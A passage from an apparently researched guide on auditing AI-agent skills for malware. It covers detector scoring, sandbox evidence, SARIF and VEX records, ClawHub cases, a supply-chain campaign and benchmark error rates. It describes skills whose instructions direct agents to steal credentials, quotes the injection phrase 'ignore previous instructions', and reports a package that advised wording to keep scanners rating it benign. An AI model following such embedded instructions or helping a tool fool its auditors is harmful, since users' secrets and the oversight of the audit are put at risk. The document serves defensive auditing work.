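| Weak supporting evidence of intent, not seen in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| Apparent intent without a clear source or corroboration | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Intent traced to a specific instruction, path or piece of code in the skill | 0.70 | – |
| A dangerous operation in the skill's files that the sandbox agent blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
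| Behaviour seen directly in the run | 1.00 | – |
| Behaviour seen in the run and in several independent records | 1.15 | – |

No pattern can score more than 100. The detector then combines the patterns:

S = min(100, strongest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + B).

B adds 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence trace back to the skill. Observations of the same underlying claim count once. The strongest pattern dominates by design, because an average could hide a severe finding among trivial ones. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

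For example, a skill might have two patterns and no bonus. The sandbox agent reports that the skill steals credentials, a pattern with a base score of 100, and the auditor finds the instruction in SKILL.md, so this pattern scores 0.70 × 100 = 70. The other pattern has low severity and only weak supporting evidence, so it scores 0.50 × 40 = 20. The total is 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 72, far above the threshold.

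Now suppose the credential theft appears only in the agent's commentary, and nothing in the skill's files corresponds to it. The pattern would score 0.45 × 100 = 45, but the limit reduces this to 25. The total is 25 + 2 = 27, below the threshold. The alleged behaviour is equally serious in both cases, and the totals differ only because the skill's files contain no evidence of it in this one.

The weights are a heuristic, and Truong-Le and colleagues say the score is not a probability of malice. They did not test how changing any single weight or limit affects the results. If the limit of 25 were raised to 35, for example, the skill in the second case would score 37 and count as malicious.

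The formula also has no negative term, so evidence of an innocent purpose can't lower a score, although doubts about the evidence behind it can. An upload that matches one of the detector's patterns gets the same score whether the file went to the user's own account or to a thief. Such counterevidence counts only later, when a language model weighs the score together with everything else.

That later stage does not always use counterevidence well. One of the system's five false alarms was research-lookup, a benign skill whose setup guide downloads the vendor's installation script and immediately runs it. The skill also sends an API key to the service the key is for. The sandbox score was 27.5. The system's report described the installation command as benign with a confidence of 100, but also listed it as remote code execution with a confidence of 92. The final verdict was "malware" with a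 score of 92.

The system had found and recorded the right explanation, but the accusation stayed in the report as if unanswered. An auditor can avoid this by attaching each piece of counterevidence to the finding it concerns and settling that finding before judging the tool. The remaining risk in research-lookup, that somebody could tamper with the vendor's script, belongs in a separate, lower-severity finding.

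### When added evidence clears too much

Truong-Le and colleagues also tested how different kinds of evidence change the verdict. The same group of language models judged the same 80 malicious and 60 benign skills four times, using the skill's text alone, the text with static findings (the results of pattern rules), the text with sandbox evidence, and all three together. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

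| Evidence supplied | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Malicious share of the skills passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 21 | 26 | 40% |
| Text and static findings | 3 | 52 | 48% |
| Text and sandbox evidence | 5 | 17 | 24% |
| Text and both | 5 | 12 | 18% |

Adding static findings removed 18 false alarms but doubled the number of missed attacks. Much of the drop in false alarms came from flagging far fewer skills of any kind, so the false-alarm count alone overstates the improvement. A pass from this version was weaker evidence that a skill was safe than a pass from the text alone, because nearly half of the skills that passed were malicious.

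This is surprising because static findings are warnings, and one might expect warnings to produce more flags. Truong-Le and colleagues don't establish the cause. Pattern rules may mostly match ordinary code, so a long list of minor findings makes a skill look like normal software. The findings may also draw attention to the scripts and away from the written instructions, where many attacks are. Or the models may have treated the absence of a severe finding as a sign of safety, which would be a false assurance of the kind Liu and Gao studied.

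Liu and Gao saw something similar in an early experiment with 30 pairs of functions. Without help, a model judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. When it had to work through the analysis program's results as a checklist, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. The experiment was small, but anyone designing an audit form should keep it in mind, because an auditor who has explained every item on a list may feel that the tool has been cleared, even if its worst behaviour was never listed.

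Compared with the text alone, sandbox evidence removed 16 false alarms and 9 misses. Adding static findings to the sandbox evidence caught five more attacks without losing any or raising new false alarms, so the static findings, which did so much harm on their own, seem useful alongside a record of what happened. The evidence for this added benefit is thin. All five changes were in the same direction, but chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time, and the team ran each skill in the sandbox only once.

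Some of the sandbox's benefit may also come from getting a second opinion from a better model, rather than from watching the skill run. Claude Opus 4.8 tried out the skills, while Qwen3.5 122B, which is probably less capable, gave the verdicts. The sandbox evidence included Opus's written comments on which instructions it had refused to follow and why.

Based on the table, whenever a new kind of evidence reduces false alarms, the people running the audit should also check how often it clears known malicious tools. If it clears them at nearly the same rate as benign tools, it isn't working as counterevidence.

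### What a sandbox run cannot settle

Observed behaviour is the hardest counterevidence to fake, but a harmless run is only weak evidence that a tool is benign. Truong-Le and colleagues gave each skill one attempt of at most five minutes. The agent decided which actions to try, used dummy data, and avoided real credentials and unknown remote code. Malicious behaviour triggered only by a certain date, a real password or an unusual request would have had little chance to appear.

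Suppose a malicious tool does something harmful in one use out of 20. A single run would look clean 95% of the time, so a clean run would multiply the odds of malice by only 0.95. The auditor would need 59 clean runs before the chance of missing the behaviour fell below 5%. This calculation assumes that test runs resemble ordinary use. If the harmful code depends on something the sandbox never provides, even a thousand clean runs would be no evidence that the code is absent.

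A clean run is stronger evidence when the auditor designs it to test the finding. For the transcription skill, the auditor could place a marked document next to the recording, start a transcription and inspect the upload. If the document is absent, this is direct evidence about that request. Reading the code can then show whether other conditions would change what the skill uploads.

Wu, Li and Liu combined test runs with reading when they reused the collection of 157 malicious skills, 56 of which they could still obtain. Twelve of these showed no malicious behaviour in a test run. They also read each of the 12 before removing them from their benchmark as possibly mislabelled.

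Sandbox evidence can also make a harmless skill look malicious. When the agent in the sandbox refuses to run a command, the log may contain a sentence such as "I did not send the credentials", which is not evidence that the skill tried to send any. Truong-Le and colleagues trace each such statement back to the skill's files. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to send credentials, that instruction is evidence of what the skill asks for, whether or not the agent obeyed. If no file contains one, the statement is just the agent's commentary. They apply similar caution to words like "exfiltration" in defensive documentation, and to programs that crash because a dependency is missing.

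Even when the skill does contain the command, a refusal shows only that the command looked risky to a cautious agent that could not check it, not that running it would have done harm. The sandbox agent has orders to skip unknown remote code, so it should refuse an honest vendor's installer as readily as malware. To learn what the command does, the auditor can download the installer without running it and compare it with the vendor's published version, or run it on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value.

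## Downgrading a finding, and when not to

After weighing the counterevidence, the auditor has to decide what to do with the finding. People tend to call any dismissed finding a "false positive", which groups together several decisions with different consequences.

### Four ways to change a finding

An auditor can *reject* a finding as factually wrong, as with the JavaScript function declaration that a scanner misread.

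The auditor can also *keep a finding as a benign true positive*, as with ClawCall's use of its API key. The finding then stays in the audit, usually as an advisory.

Lowering the severity is appropriate when behaviour has a good explanation but still carries some risk. In research-lookup, for example, somebody could tamper with the vendor's installation script. A severe grade for remote code execution would overstate that risk, and deleting the finding would hide it.

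Finally, the auditor can *reclassify* a finding from malicious to vulnerable or over-privileged. This changes the conclusion about the tool's author, but the tool may be just as dangerous. Users of Anthropic's Git server needed a fix as much as they would have if its flaw had been deliberate.

The choice matters because other people act on it. If an auditor rejects the ClawCall finding as wrong, the scanner's developers may stop it from reporting keys sent to servers, and it will then miss the next stolen key. Microsoft makes security analysts choose a reason when they close an incident, and the options separate activity that was "suspicious but expected" from faulty alert logic. An answer on Microsoft's support site illustrates the first with somebody who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change, and most companies would still want an alert the next time that happened.

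### From the three checks to a decision

The table applies to one finding at a time.

| Does the tool do what the finding reports? | Does the task need it? | Is it within bounds? | Counterevidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The code or a test contradicts the finding | Reject the finding |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Explains the particular secret, file or recipient | Keep as a benign true positive, with an advisory |
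| Yes | Yes | Mostly | Explains the behaviour but leaves a smaller risk | Lower the severity to match that risk |
| Yes | Yes | No | Points to a missing limit, not deliberate collection | Reclassify as vulnerable or over-privileged |
| Yes | No | No, but no data reaches a new recipient | Points to an honest shortcut | Reclassify as over-privileged |
| Yes | Yes or no | No, or unknown | Nothing specific | Keep the finding unchanged |
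| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Good evidence on both sides | Keep it and send it to a person |

OpenClaw describes a similar test for ClawHub's audits, which check whether a skill's power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". The table also requires that somebody has checked the explanation.

When the auditor cannot find out where data goes or what a key is for, the finding stays unchanged. Many findings have innocent explanations, so a hub can mark the finding as unresolved and let users decide, which harms an honest author much less than calling the tool malicious.

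An auditor should not downgrade a finding while any of the following is true:

- The only explanation comes from the tool's author.
- The tool runs hidden or encoded text that nobody has decoded.
- The tool downloads and runs code that the auditor has not examined, or that can change after the audit.
- The behaviour could be part of an abuse chain, and nobody has followed the data to its destination.
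- The tool switches off approval or sandboxing, and the only reason is convenience.
- The evidence comes from a different version of the tool.

iret77, the publisher of a ClawHub skill called clawsy, argued that its "suspicious" flag was a false positive because version 0.9.34 contained only documentation. But the instructions in that version told the reader to download an installation script from GitHub and run it immediately. Earlier versions had included an installation script in the package itself, where a scanner could read it.

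The publisher may well be honest, and says that everything the old script did was legitimate. But an auditor has less to check in the new package, and the script on GitHub can change without a new release on ClawHub. The auditor could resolve this by reading the script and asking the publisher to link to one fixed version. OpenClaw's marketplace rules prohibit such installers when users cannot clearly review what they run, so a hub could refuse the listing without accusing anyone of malice.

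Some advice written for publishers is risky for outside auditors to follow. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends blocking a release with critical or high findings until someone fixes or formally accepts them, which is sensible for anyone. It also recommends rewriting the description or changing the code when a skill's behaviour doesn't match its description. Either works for an honest publisher who forgot to mention a feature, but an attacker could also rewrite the description to match the malicious behaviour.

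NVIDIA also tells publishers to remove hidden instructions before release. Hidden instructions that an auditor finds in somebody else's skill are evidence about the author, even after the author deletes them.

### When a person should decide

A person should decide when strong evidence conflicts, even if a model is confident of its answer, and should also decide policy questions. Because language models seem to accept reassurance easily, a person should also decide whether to withdraw a "malicious" verdict or downgrade a finding about irreversible harm.

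Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers record separate judgements instead of one label, including the skill's declared purpose, its privileges, who receives data, how it handles secrets, and whether it keeps running after the task. They also suggest publishing how often reviewers disagree. This seems wise, because two reviewers who disagree about whether a skill is malicious may agree on everything it does and differ only on whether the user consented.

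### What the record must hold

Someone who later doubts a downgrade should be able to check it without repeating the audit. The record needs the original finding and severity, the evidence, the reason for the downgrade, the reviewer's name, the exact version covered, and the events that would reopen the decision. To identify that version, the record should include a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if any of them does, because an author can change files without changing the version number.

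SARIF, the standards body OASIS's format for code-analysis results, lets a team keep a dismissed result in the file with a "suppression" attached. One purpose is to let the team show an auditor that it examined every result its company's policy covers, and either fixed each one or explicitly decided not to. The corrections in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) left the suppression fields unchanged.

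| What the record needs | Where SARIF puts it |
|---|---|
| Original finding | The result itself |
| State of the decision | `status`: accepted, under review or rejected |
| Reason and evidence | `justification`: free text |
| Where the decision is stored | `kind` (in the source code or outside it) and `location` |
| Link to a fuller record | `guid`, an identifier that can match an entry in another database |
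| Reviewer, version covered, reopening conditions | No field in the suppression |

SARIF requires only `kind` in a suppression, so a suppression with no reason is still valid. Auditors who use the format should also require `status` and `justification`, and store the missing items in a linked record.

The `kind` field matters more for add-ons than for a company's own software. GitHub's *About SARIF output* describes the results of CodeQL, a code-analysis tool that records suppressions in the source code. This is convenient for developers in code they wrote themselves, but an attacker may have written the suppressions in a third-party skill, so the auditor should ignore them and store their own decisions elsewhere.

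A proposed downgrade should have no effect until somebody accepts it. In *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact*, Bhat proposed a similar rule for GitLab, a software development platform. Under that rule, the report leaves out a suppressed finding unless any of its suppressions is under review or rejected.

OASIS notes that development tools usually hide suppressed results from users. That is fine for a finding the auditor rejected as wrong, but users still need to see a benign true positive, because it shows what access they are granting. OASIS also advises caution when displaying or sharing justifications, because users write them. If a language model reads the record, it should treat the justification as a claim to check, since the text could contain instructions meant for the model.

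Bulk suppression makes it easy to clear findings that nobody has read. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* can save accepted findings in a baseline file, and later scans leave them out of the score. One command accepts every current finding. A publisher who has reviewed their own skill might reasonably use that command, but running it on a stranger's skill would accept any attack the scanner had found. The baseline can also use broad rules, such as one that covers a type of finding in a given file. These rules still match after the code changes, so they could hide a new, worse finding of the same type.

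getcommit.dev's *NVIDIA SkillSpector and the Runtime Trust Gap* describes a filter with this weakness. In one scan, it reduced 52 findings to 19 confirmed ones, downgrading 16 and suppressing 17. One of its checks suppresses or downgrades prompt-injection findings in documentation files, and the example settings count every Markdown file as documentation. SKILL.md is a Markdown file, and it is where Liu and colleagues found most of the attack techniques in their study. The post also reports a false-positive rate of 63%, but this is just the share of findings that the filter downgraded or suppressed.

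### What carries over from VEX

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a standard for stating whether a vulnerability affects a piece of software. *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out the basics. An earlier CISA guide, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), lists four statuses (not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation) and five standard reasons for "not affected". CISA has since archived the guide, so it may not match current practice, but its reasons are still a useful model because each is specific enough to check.

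| Reason for "not affected" | Example for a vulnerability | Does it work for suspected malice? |
|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | A product without Java code cannot have the flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. | Yes. A scanner may report something the package does not contain. |
| The vulnerable code is absent | The flaw entered the component in a later version. | Yes, for the exact version audited. |
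| The code never runs | The program never calls the flawed function in a library. | Weakly. An agent may run any script in the package if an instruction tells it to. |
| An adversary cannot control the code | The program rejects all user input to the flawed function. | No, if the suspected adversary wrote the program. |
| Built-in protection blocks the attack | The program cleans dangerous input before using it. | Weakly, if the suspect wrote the protection. The user's own sandbox is better evidence. |

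The last three reasons are weaker when the supplier may be the attacker, because VEX was designed for attacks from outside. CISA describes each statement as an assertion by its author, often the product's supplier, which readers may accept or not. Because a supplier usually knows the product best, readers have some reason to believe its assertion that an outsider cannot exploit a flaw, but very little reason to believe its assertion that it is not itself the attacker.

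VEX also has a narrower scope, since each statement concerns a specific known vulnerability and CISA excludes chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks. An auditor can't look up malicious intent like a known flaw, and it may be visible only when the chained steps are viewed together.

"Fixed" is misleading for the same reason. A patch can remove a vulnerability, but deleting code that stole keys gives no one a reason to trust the author's next release. "Under investigation" carries over well because it lets the auditor leave a finding visible without claiming to know the answer.

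### Four skills on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues describe several ClawHub skills whose signals are hard to reconcile. They name the skills as examples, without accusing anyone, and an automated review produced the verdicts. Their descriptions are brief, so an auditor would still have to confirm the details.

The skill granola copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the session token from the desktop app where the user is already logged in. The registry rated it clean, but its SkillSpector score is 100, and on NVIDIA's published scale any score above 50 means "do not install". Each high-severity issue adds 25 points, so four are enough to reach 100, even if the skill has a good reason for each.

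This finding looks like a benign true positive. The skill needs a login to reach the notes, saves them on the user's disk and discloses that it uses a session token. The advisory should stay, because such a token often lets its holder do nearly everything the user can do in the app. An auditor might also ask whether the notes service offers a read-only key.

The roku skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku streaming devices. It can also issue commands through Telegram and through a local pipe, a channel that other programs on the computer can use. The author did not properly disclose either route, and neither has clear access control. The registry classified the skill as suspicious.

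The author's reputation makes malice unlikely, but it doesn't show who else could send commands. The auditor should reclassify the finding as a vulnerability and keep it open until the author documents the two routes and restricts who can use them. Its severity depends on what the commands would let a stranger do, from changing the channel, which is a nuisance, to running programs on the user's computer, which is a serious threat.

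The browse skill automates a web browser and openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. The registry labelled it malicious, although Koc and colleagues point out that the person who installs the skill need not be the victim. The necessity test cannot show whether the skill is malicious, because evading detection is part of its advertised task and it presumably needs its access to do that.

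Here the auditor should change the reason for the block, but the hub can keep the block. The browse skill is honest with its installer but harmful in purpose, so the decision belongs under the hub's content rules. Koc and colleagues compare it to "potentially unwanted applications", a category that Microsoft separates from malware. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* mentions audit labels such as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. A separate label for policy blocks would help people who had already installed browse, because "malicious" implies they should change their passwords, and nothing in the published description suggests the skill stole any.

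Some people would object to the block because a website's owner might want such a tool to test their own defences. This is a reasonable objection to the hub's policy, and a person should decide whether to accept it.

The last skill, agent-tinman, has a VirusTotal detection and contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a common sign of prompt injection. The registry left it marked as suspicious until a person could review it. This was probably right, because neither signal is conclusive. The registry judged only 150 of the 5,225 skills with VirusTotal positives to be malicious, and security tools often quote attack phrases. But the two signals together are more worrying than either alone.

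The reviewer should find out which file triggered the antivirus detection and what the engine identified in it. They should also check whether the phrase is an instruction to the agent or an example of an attack. If it is an example, they can reject the prompt-injection finding, but the antivirus finding would still need its own explanation.

OpenClaw can hide a ClawHub listing while a severe finding is under review and restore it after confirming a false positive. OpenClaw says authors who appeal should explain what changed or why the flag is wrong. The auditor should record these two cases differently. If the author changed the skill, the finding may still be correct for the old version, and people who installed that version need to know. If the flag was wrong, the auditor should reject the original finding.

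### The skills that eight scanners ranked highest

Security researcher Rami McCarthy's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, published on ramimac.me, compared eight scanners running without language-model analysis. It ranked skills by the number and severity of their findings and took the top five from each scanner, which gave 40 entries covering 35 different skills. AI agents, not people, then reviewed each skill and classified it as malicious, a benign true positive or a false positive.

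The agents judged none of the 40 entries malicious. The summary on the page lists 31 benign true positives and 9 false positives, but the individual entries add up to 35 and 5. By either count, the agents thought that most of the highest-ranked alerts described real behaviour with an innocent purpose.

Twelve of the 40 entries were security tools. All five entries from Cisco's scanner were versions of Evolver, a skill that modifies itself and runs shell commands. Other entries included a trading bot that handles private keys and a tool that manages a company's email accounts. Severity rankings like these seem to have the same weakness as alert counts. Cisco's scanner also missed all three known malicious skills in a separate part of the comparison.

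Some of the classifications would fail the checks in the decision table. For example, one agent called the alert on kraken, a cryptocurrency portfolio skill, a false positive because such tools normally handle credentials. The alert is a benign true positive, since kraken does handle credentials.

The trading bot received both labels, which are compatible because they concern different findings. For one scanner, an agent accepted that the bot handled private keys and called the alert a benign true positive. For another, which looks for invisible characters, an agent found none in SKILL.md and called the alert false. But the agent that rejected the second alert apparently checked only SKILL.md, and that scanner's seven findings may have been in other files. An auditor has to check the file and line that the scanner reported before rejecting a finding.

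The most doubtful clearance is of voice-devotional, a skill for spoken devotional content. An agent accepted it because it had the same "legitimate surveillance infrastructure" as a related camera skill, but a devotional skill has no obvious need for surveillance cameras. A possible innocent explanation is that the scanners were counting other skills' code, since another agent found that the camera skill's own SKILL.md was empty and that its folder held several skills. The first agent should have checked this before clearing the skill.

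Each label also covers every finding in its entry, and one entry had 3,255 findings. The comparison therefore helps explain why scanners raise alarms, but it is weak evidence that the 35 skills are safe.

### One backup skill in three versions

A hypothetical backup skill shows how small differences in a tool change the decision whether to downgrade a finding. The skill copies a folder to the user's online storage every evening. The audit uses SkillSpector's severity grades.

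Version A reads one API key by name and uploads the folder to a destination the user chose during setup. It would probably trigger three findings: a critical one for sending a credential over the network, and two high ones for uploading file contents and reading a credential. These add up to 100 points, the maximum score, even though the skill is a legitimate backup tool.

The auditor plants a marked file outside the chosen folder and runs a backup. The network log shows data going only to the storage service that issued the key, and the upload does not contain the marked file. The code also rejects any destination the user did not choose. The auditor therefore downgrades all three findings to advisories.

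Version B works the same way, except that it reads every credential stored on the computer to find the one it needs. The auditor plants dummy credentials, follows their values through the code and searches the upload for them. They also check whether the skill writes a log into the folder it backs up, because the log could contain credentials and would be uploaded with everything else. They find no leak, and the code looks like a shortcut by an author who did not want to ask for the key's name. The skill is over-privileged, but there is no good reason to call it malicious. The severity stays high because one careless update could expose every credential.

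Version C has the same code as B but also sends the computer's name, the user's name and a list of installed programs to a server that the description does not mention. The author says this information helps diagnose crashes.

| Version and finding | Original severity | Needed? | Within bounds? | Counterevidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads one credential | High | Yes | Yes | The code requests only that key | Benign true positive, advisory |
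| A: sends the key to a server | Critical | Yes | Yes | The log shows only the service that issued it | Benign true positive, advisory |
| A: uploads files | High | Yes | Yes | The marked file stayed out of the upload | Benign true positive, advisory |
| B: reads every stored credential | High | No, it needs one | No | The dummy credentials never left the computer | Over-privileged, still high |
| B: sends the key and files | Critical and high | Yes | Yes | The tests from A gave the same results on B | Benign true positives, advisories |
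| C: sends host data to an undeclared server | Medium | No | No | Only the author's word | Finding stands, raised to high |
| C: reads every stored credential | High | No | No | The shortcut no longer explains enough | Finding stands |
| C: sends the key and files | Critical and high | Yes | Unknown | A second server now receives data | Findings stand |

The code that reads credentials is identical in B and C, but the auditor reaches different decisions about it. B had no way to send the extra credentials anywhere, whereas C also has an unexplained connection to somebody else's server. Finding no credentials in one test transmission doesn't rule them out in the next.

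A hub should block C while a person investigates. Many programs collect crash information, so the author's explanation could be true, and the auditor should not yet call the skill malicious. Adding the server to the description would not be enough, because a backup does not need a list of installed programs. The author could remove the transmission, or make it optional and limit it to crash details. Either change would produce a new version that needs its own audit.

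The record for B's credential finding might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Original finding | Reads all stored credentials; high severity; file and line number |
| Decision | Reclassified from suspected theft to over-privileged; severity unchanged |
| Evidence | Code trace, network logs from two test backups, and a search of the uploads for dummy credentials |
| Reason | The skill reads credentials it does not need but does not store or send them |
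| Reviewer | Name, date, and confirmation of no connection to the author |
| Version covered | Version B, with a hash of the whole package |
| Reopen if | Any file changes, the skill contacts a new server, or a user reports a misused credential |

An auditor who kept this record would have to reopen the decision when C appeared, because C's files have changed and it contacts a new server.

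## Finding wrong downgrades and testing the audit

A developer whose tool is wrongly blocked usually complains, but hardly anyone complains about a wrong downgrade, because often only the attacker knows about it. An audit team therefore has to look for wrong downgrades itself. Most of them probably have one of four causes.

| Cause | Sign in the record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible purpose hid the attack | The reason explains a type of access but not the particular file or recipient | Write down what the task should send and to whom, then compare that with a recorded run |
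| The reviewer trusted the author's text | Every piece of counterevidence comes from the package's own words | Decide again using only code, test runs and outside sources |
| The evidence was incomplete | The record omits files, or counts a failed scan as a clean one | Read every file the tool refers to, and design a test run around the finding |
| The tool changed after approval | The package or the content it fetches no longer matches the record | Suspend the downgrade and audit the new version |

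### Plausible purposes and missing evidence

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) gives the example of a skill that drafts a report and emails it to a recipient the user has named. A malicious version does the same job and also emails that recipient a file of the user's credentials. Both emails go to an approved address, so a reviewer who checks only where data goes would clear both. A reviewer who first decides what the task should send is much more likely to notice the credentials.

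The harmful part of a tool can also lie outside the part the reviewer examined. Xygeni's *SkillLeak, Browser Credential Theft via MCP Skill* describes a package that sets up AI coding assistants. It had 71 releases, and its installation step doesn't access any credentials. But the package includes a skill for testing websites, and when that skill connects to the browser, it decrypts every password saved there. A browser test might need the login for one application, but not the user's bank password. An auditor who cleared the package because its installation step was harmless would have missed what the skill does.

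Reading every file should expose a case like this, but some attacks appear only when the tool runs. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a method that identifies a skill's risky functions, generates tasks to exercise them, and records what an agent does during those tasks in a sandbox. On 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, the method caught 44 attacks and flagged 4 benign skills. The best scanner that only read the files had an accuracy of 77% and flagged 6 benign skills, so it caught 33 attacks. The method caught substantially more attacks, but the difference of two false alarms could easily be chance.

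A scan that never ran is another gap. Koc and colleagues count a scan that failed, went out of date or returned nothing as "non-positive". That is reasonable for measuring how often scanners agree, but an auditor who downgraded a finding on that basis would be mistaking missing evidence for counterevidence.

### A package that tries to steer its audit

ClawHub's *AI Agent Security Audit & Compliance Assessment* audits a skill that assesses the security of AI agents. The skill's main instructions only tell the agent to read information, and ClawHub says they appear safe. But the package contained a file advising on wording that would keep scanners rating the skill benign. SkillSpector raised five high-severity findings, and ClawHub concluded that the skill needed human review.

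This seems right, even though nothing on the page suggests that the skill harms anyone. An honest author might have written the file after a frank description set off a false alarm. But the file still shows that somebody wanted the package's wording to influence scanners. The auditor should therefore give no weight to reassuring statements in that package and settle each finding from the code and test runs.

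Passages in a package about audits or scan results can directly sway a language model that is auditing it. A team using a model should first search for such passages and send any matches to a person before the model gives a verdict. Some matches will be innocent, since security tools have good reasons to mention scanners.

### Skills that turned malicious after gaining installs

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in July 2026 against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The attacker copied Paperclip's real skills, listed the copies on the marketplace Skills.sh, and made them malicious several days later.

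| Date | What happened | What an audit of the skill files would have found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a look-alike organisation and copies Paperclip's code | Exact copies of the real skills |
| 5 July | The copied skills first show installs on Skills.sh | Exact copies of the real skills |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository | Exact copies of the real skills |
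| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills | An attack |
| 30 July | The attacker adds another way to start the malware | An attack, in a changed package |
| 2 August | Skills.sh and GitHub remove the listings and repositories | – |

The malware searched more than 100 places where developers keep keys and passwords, and sent the contents to the attacker. By 2 August the skills' install counters totalled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this isn't the number of people who installed them, because the counters don't record unique users and the total combines several skills.

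Most of those installs probably came after the skills turned malicious. On 11 July, the marketplace's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills. Even at that rate, those six would have collected only about 280,000 installs between 5 and 11 July. The clean days mattered mainly because they gave the listings a history before there was anything malicious to find.

An auditor who cleared the skill files on 5 July would have been right about the files. The warning sign was the publisher, a new account distributing somebody else's skills under a nearly identical name. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. The same attacker also uploaded malware twice to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and others reported it within two hours each time.

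Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it stands to gain from alarming results. But its researchers published dates and file hashes that others can check, and both platforms removed the material within 12 hours of hearing from them.

The case leads to a general rule. An auditor bases a downgrade on evidence about a package P and the content F that it fetches, such as an installation script or a web page of instructions. Later users install P′ and fetch F′. The evidence still applies to them only if

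P′ = P and F′ = F.

A hash of the package detects changes to the package but not to the content the tool fetches. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports an experiment in which scanners cleared a skill and the security firm AIR then changed a page the skill linked to, leaving the package the same. A downgrade should therefore cover one version of a tool together with the content it fetches, and it should lapse when either changes. Gao and colleagues apply the first half of this rule by tying each approval to one exact version of a skill.

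Some fetched content is meant to change, such as the temperatures in a weather forecast. An auditor can accept this for data in a fixed format, but code that the tool runs and instructions that the agent follows need a fixed version, as with clawsy's installation script.

Fully auditing every update would take a large hub a lot of work. Comparing the old and new versions, and reopening only the downgrades whose reasons are affected by the change, would take less. A new network connection, like the one in version C of the backup skill, affects the reasons for nearly all downgrades.

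### SKILLLITE's errors on three benchmarks

Besides finding individual mistakes, a team needs to know how often its method makes them. It can estimate this with a benchmark, a collection of tools with labels that researchers treat as correct. *SKILLLITE* used three benchmarks to compare its system with several scanners, including SkillWard from Fangcun AI. The miss rate in the table is the share of malicious skills that a scanner passes, or 1 minus recall.

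| Benchmark | Malicious and benign skills | SKILLLITE: false-positive rate | SKILLLITE: miss rate | SkillWard: false-positive rate | SkillWard: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 and 4,000 | 0.051 | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.393 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 and 1,643 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.180 |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 157 and 299 | 0.048 | 0.263 | 0.003 | 0.929 |

The malicious skills in the third benchmark are the 157 that Liu and colleagues found in public registries. *SKILLLITE* has nearly the same false-positive rate on all three benchmarks, but it misses these real attacks almost seven times as often as it misses those in SkillTrustBench. If the missed attacks fitted the skills' stated functions, as the researchers suggest, a plausible purpose misled the system just as it misleads a reviewer.

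SkillWard flagged only 1 of the 299 benign skills in the third benchmark but missed 146 of the 157 malicious ones. Of the 12 skills it flagged, 11 were malicious, so its precision was 0.917, slightly better than the 0.892 for *SKILLLITE*. A team that looked only at false alarms or precision would prefer SkillWard and let through 93% of the malicious skills.

Even the miss rate of 0.263 may be too low. One publisher's near-identical skills account for 85 of the 157. If *SKILLLITE* caught all of those, it caught only about 31 of the other 72, or 43%. Nobody has published that split, but the system's results on this benchmark do vary by package type. Its F1 score was 0.925 for packages written in one programming language and below 0.5 for packages with several languages or no code. However, the labels that Yang and colleagues disputed could have inflated the miss rate.

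The low false-positive rate also depends on the language model. The figures in the table come from Gemma4 E4B. With DeepSeek-R1 8B, run without its reasoning step, the same system flagged 23% to 36% of benign skills, depending on the benchmark. A team that changes the model should measure both kinds of error again.

### What the benchmarks leave out

SkillTrustBench has a third class, "suspicious", which is the closest to the dual-use problem. Its 1,014 samples make up 18% of the benchmark, but the evaluation of *SKILLLITE* excluded them because the system gives only two verdicts.

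Including the missing class could change the false-positive rate a great deal. If all 1,014 samples were harmless and the system flagged half of them, the rate on the benchmark would be about 22% instead of 5%. This is only an illustration, because some of the samples are presumably not harmless. The published 5% covers only skills that somebody had already judged clearly benign.

*MalSkillBench* has better evidence than most benchmarks that its malicious skills behave as labelled. A language model generated 3,214 of its 3,944 malicious samples, and each of these had to pass a test run. A coding agent loads the skill in a sandbox and receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose, while monitors record system calls and file changes. A sample passes if the record contains a predicted sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular server, or if a second language model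 decides with at least 0.7 confidence that the predicted behaviour occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed.

This verification is weaker for attacks that consist of written instructions, because many of them leave no trace in the system calls and their labels depend largely on the second model's judgement. A sample also passes if the agent notices the malicious instruction and refuses it, so "runtime-verified" does not always mean that the attack worked.

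Two reviewers checked 300 of the generated samples and agreed that all were malicious and correctly labelled. This is reassuring, but the 300 included no benign skills, so a reviewer who expected every sample to be malicious would have had the same perfect score. The reviewers could also see the evidence from the test runs.

The evidence for the benign half of the benchmark is weaker. The researchers took 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub and relied on the platform's own screening. Zenity (2026), announcing its own analysis service, reports a malicious skill that collected more than 250,000 installs before anyone noticed, so popularity doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. Screening can also make the test too easy. If ClawHub had already removed honest skills that look dangerous, the benchmark can't show how often a scanner would wrongly flag them.

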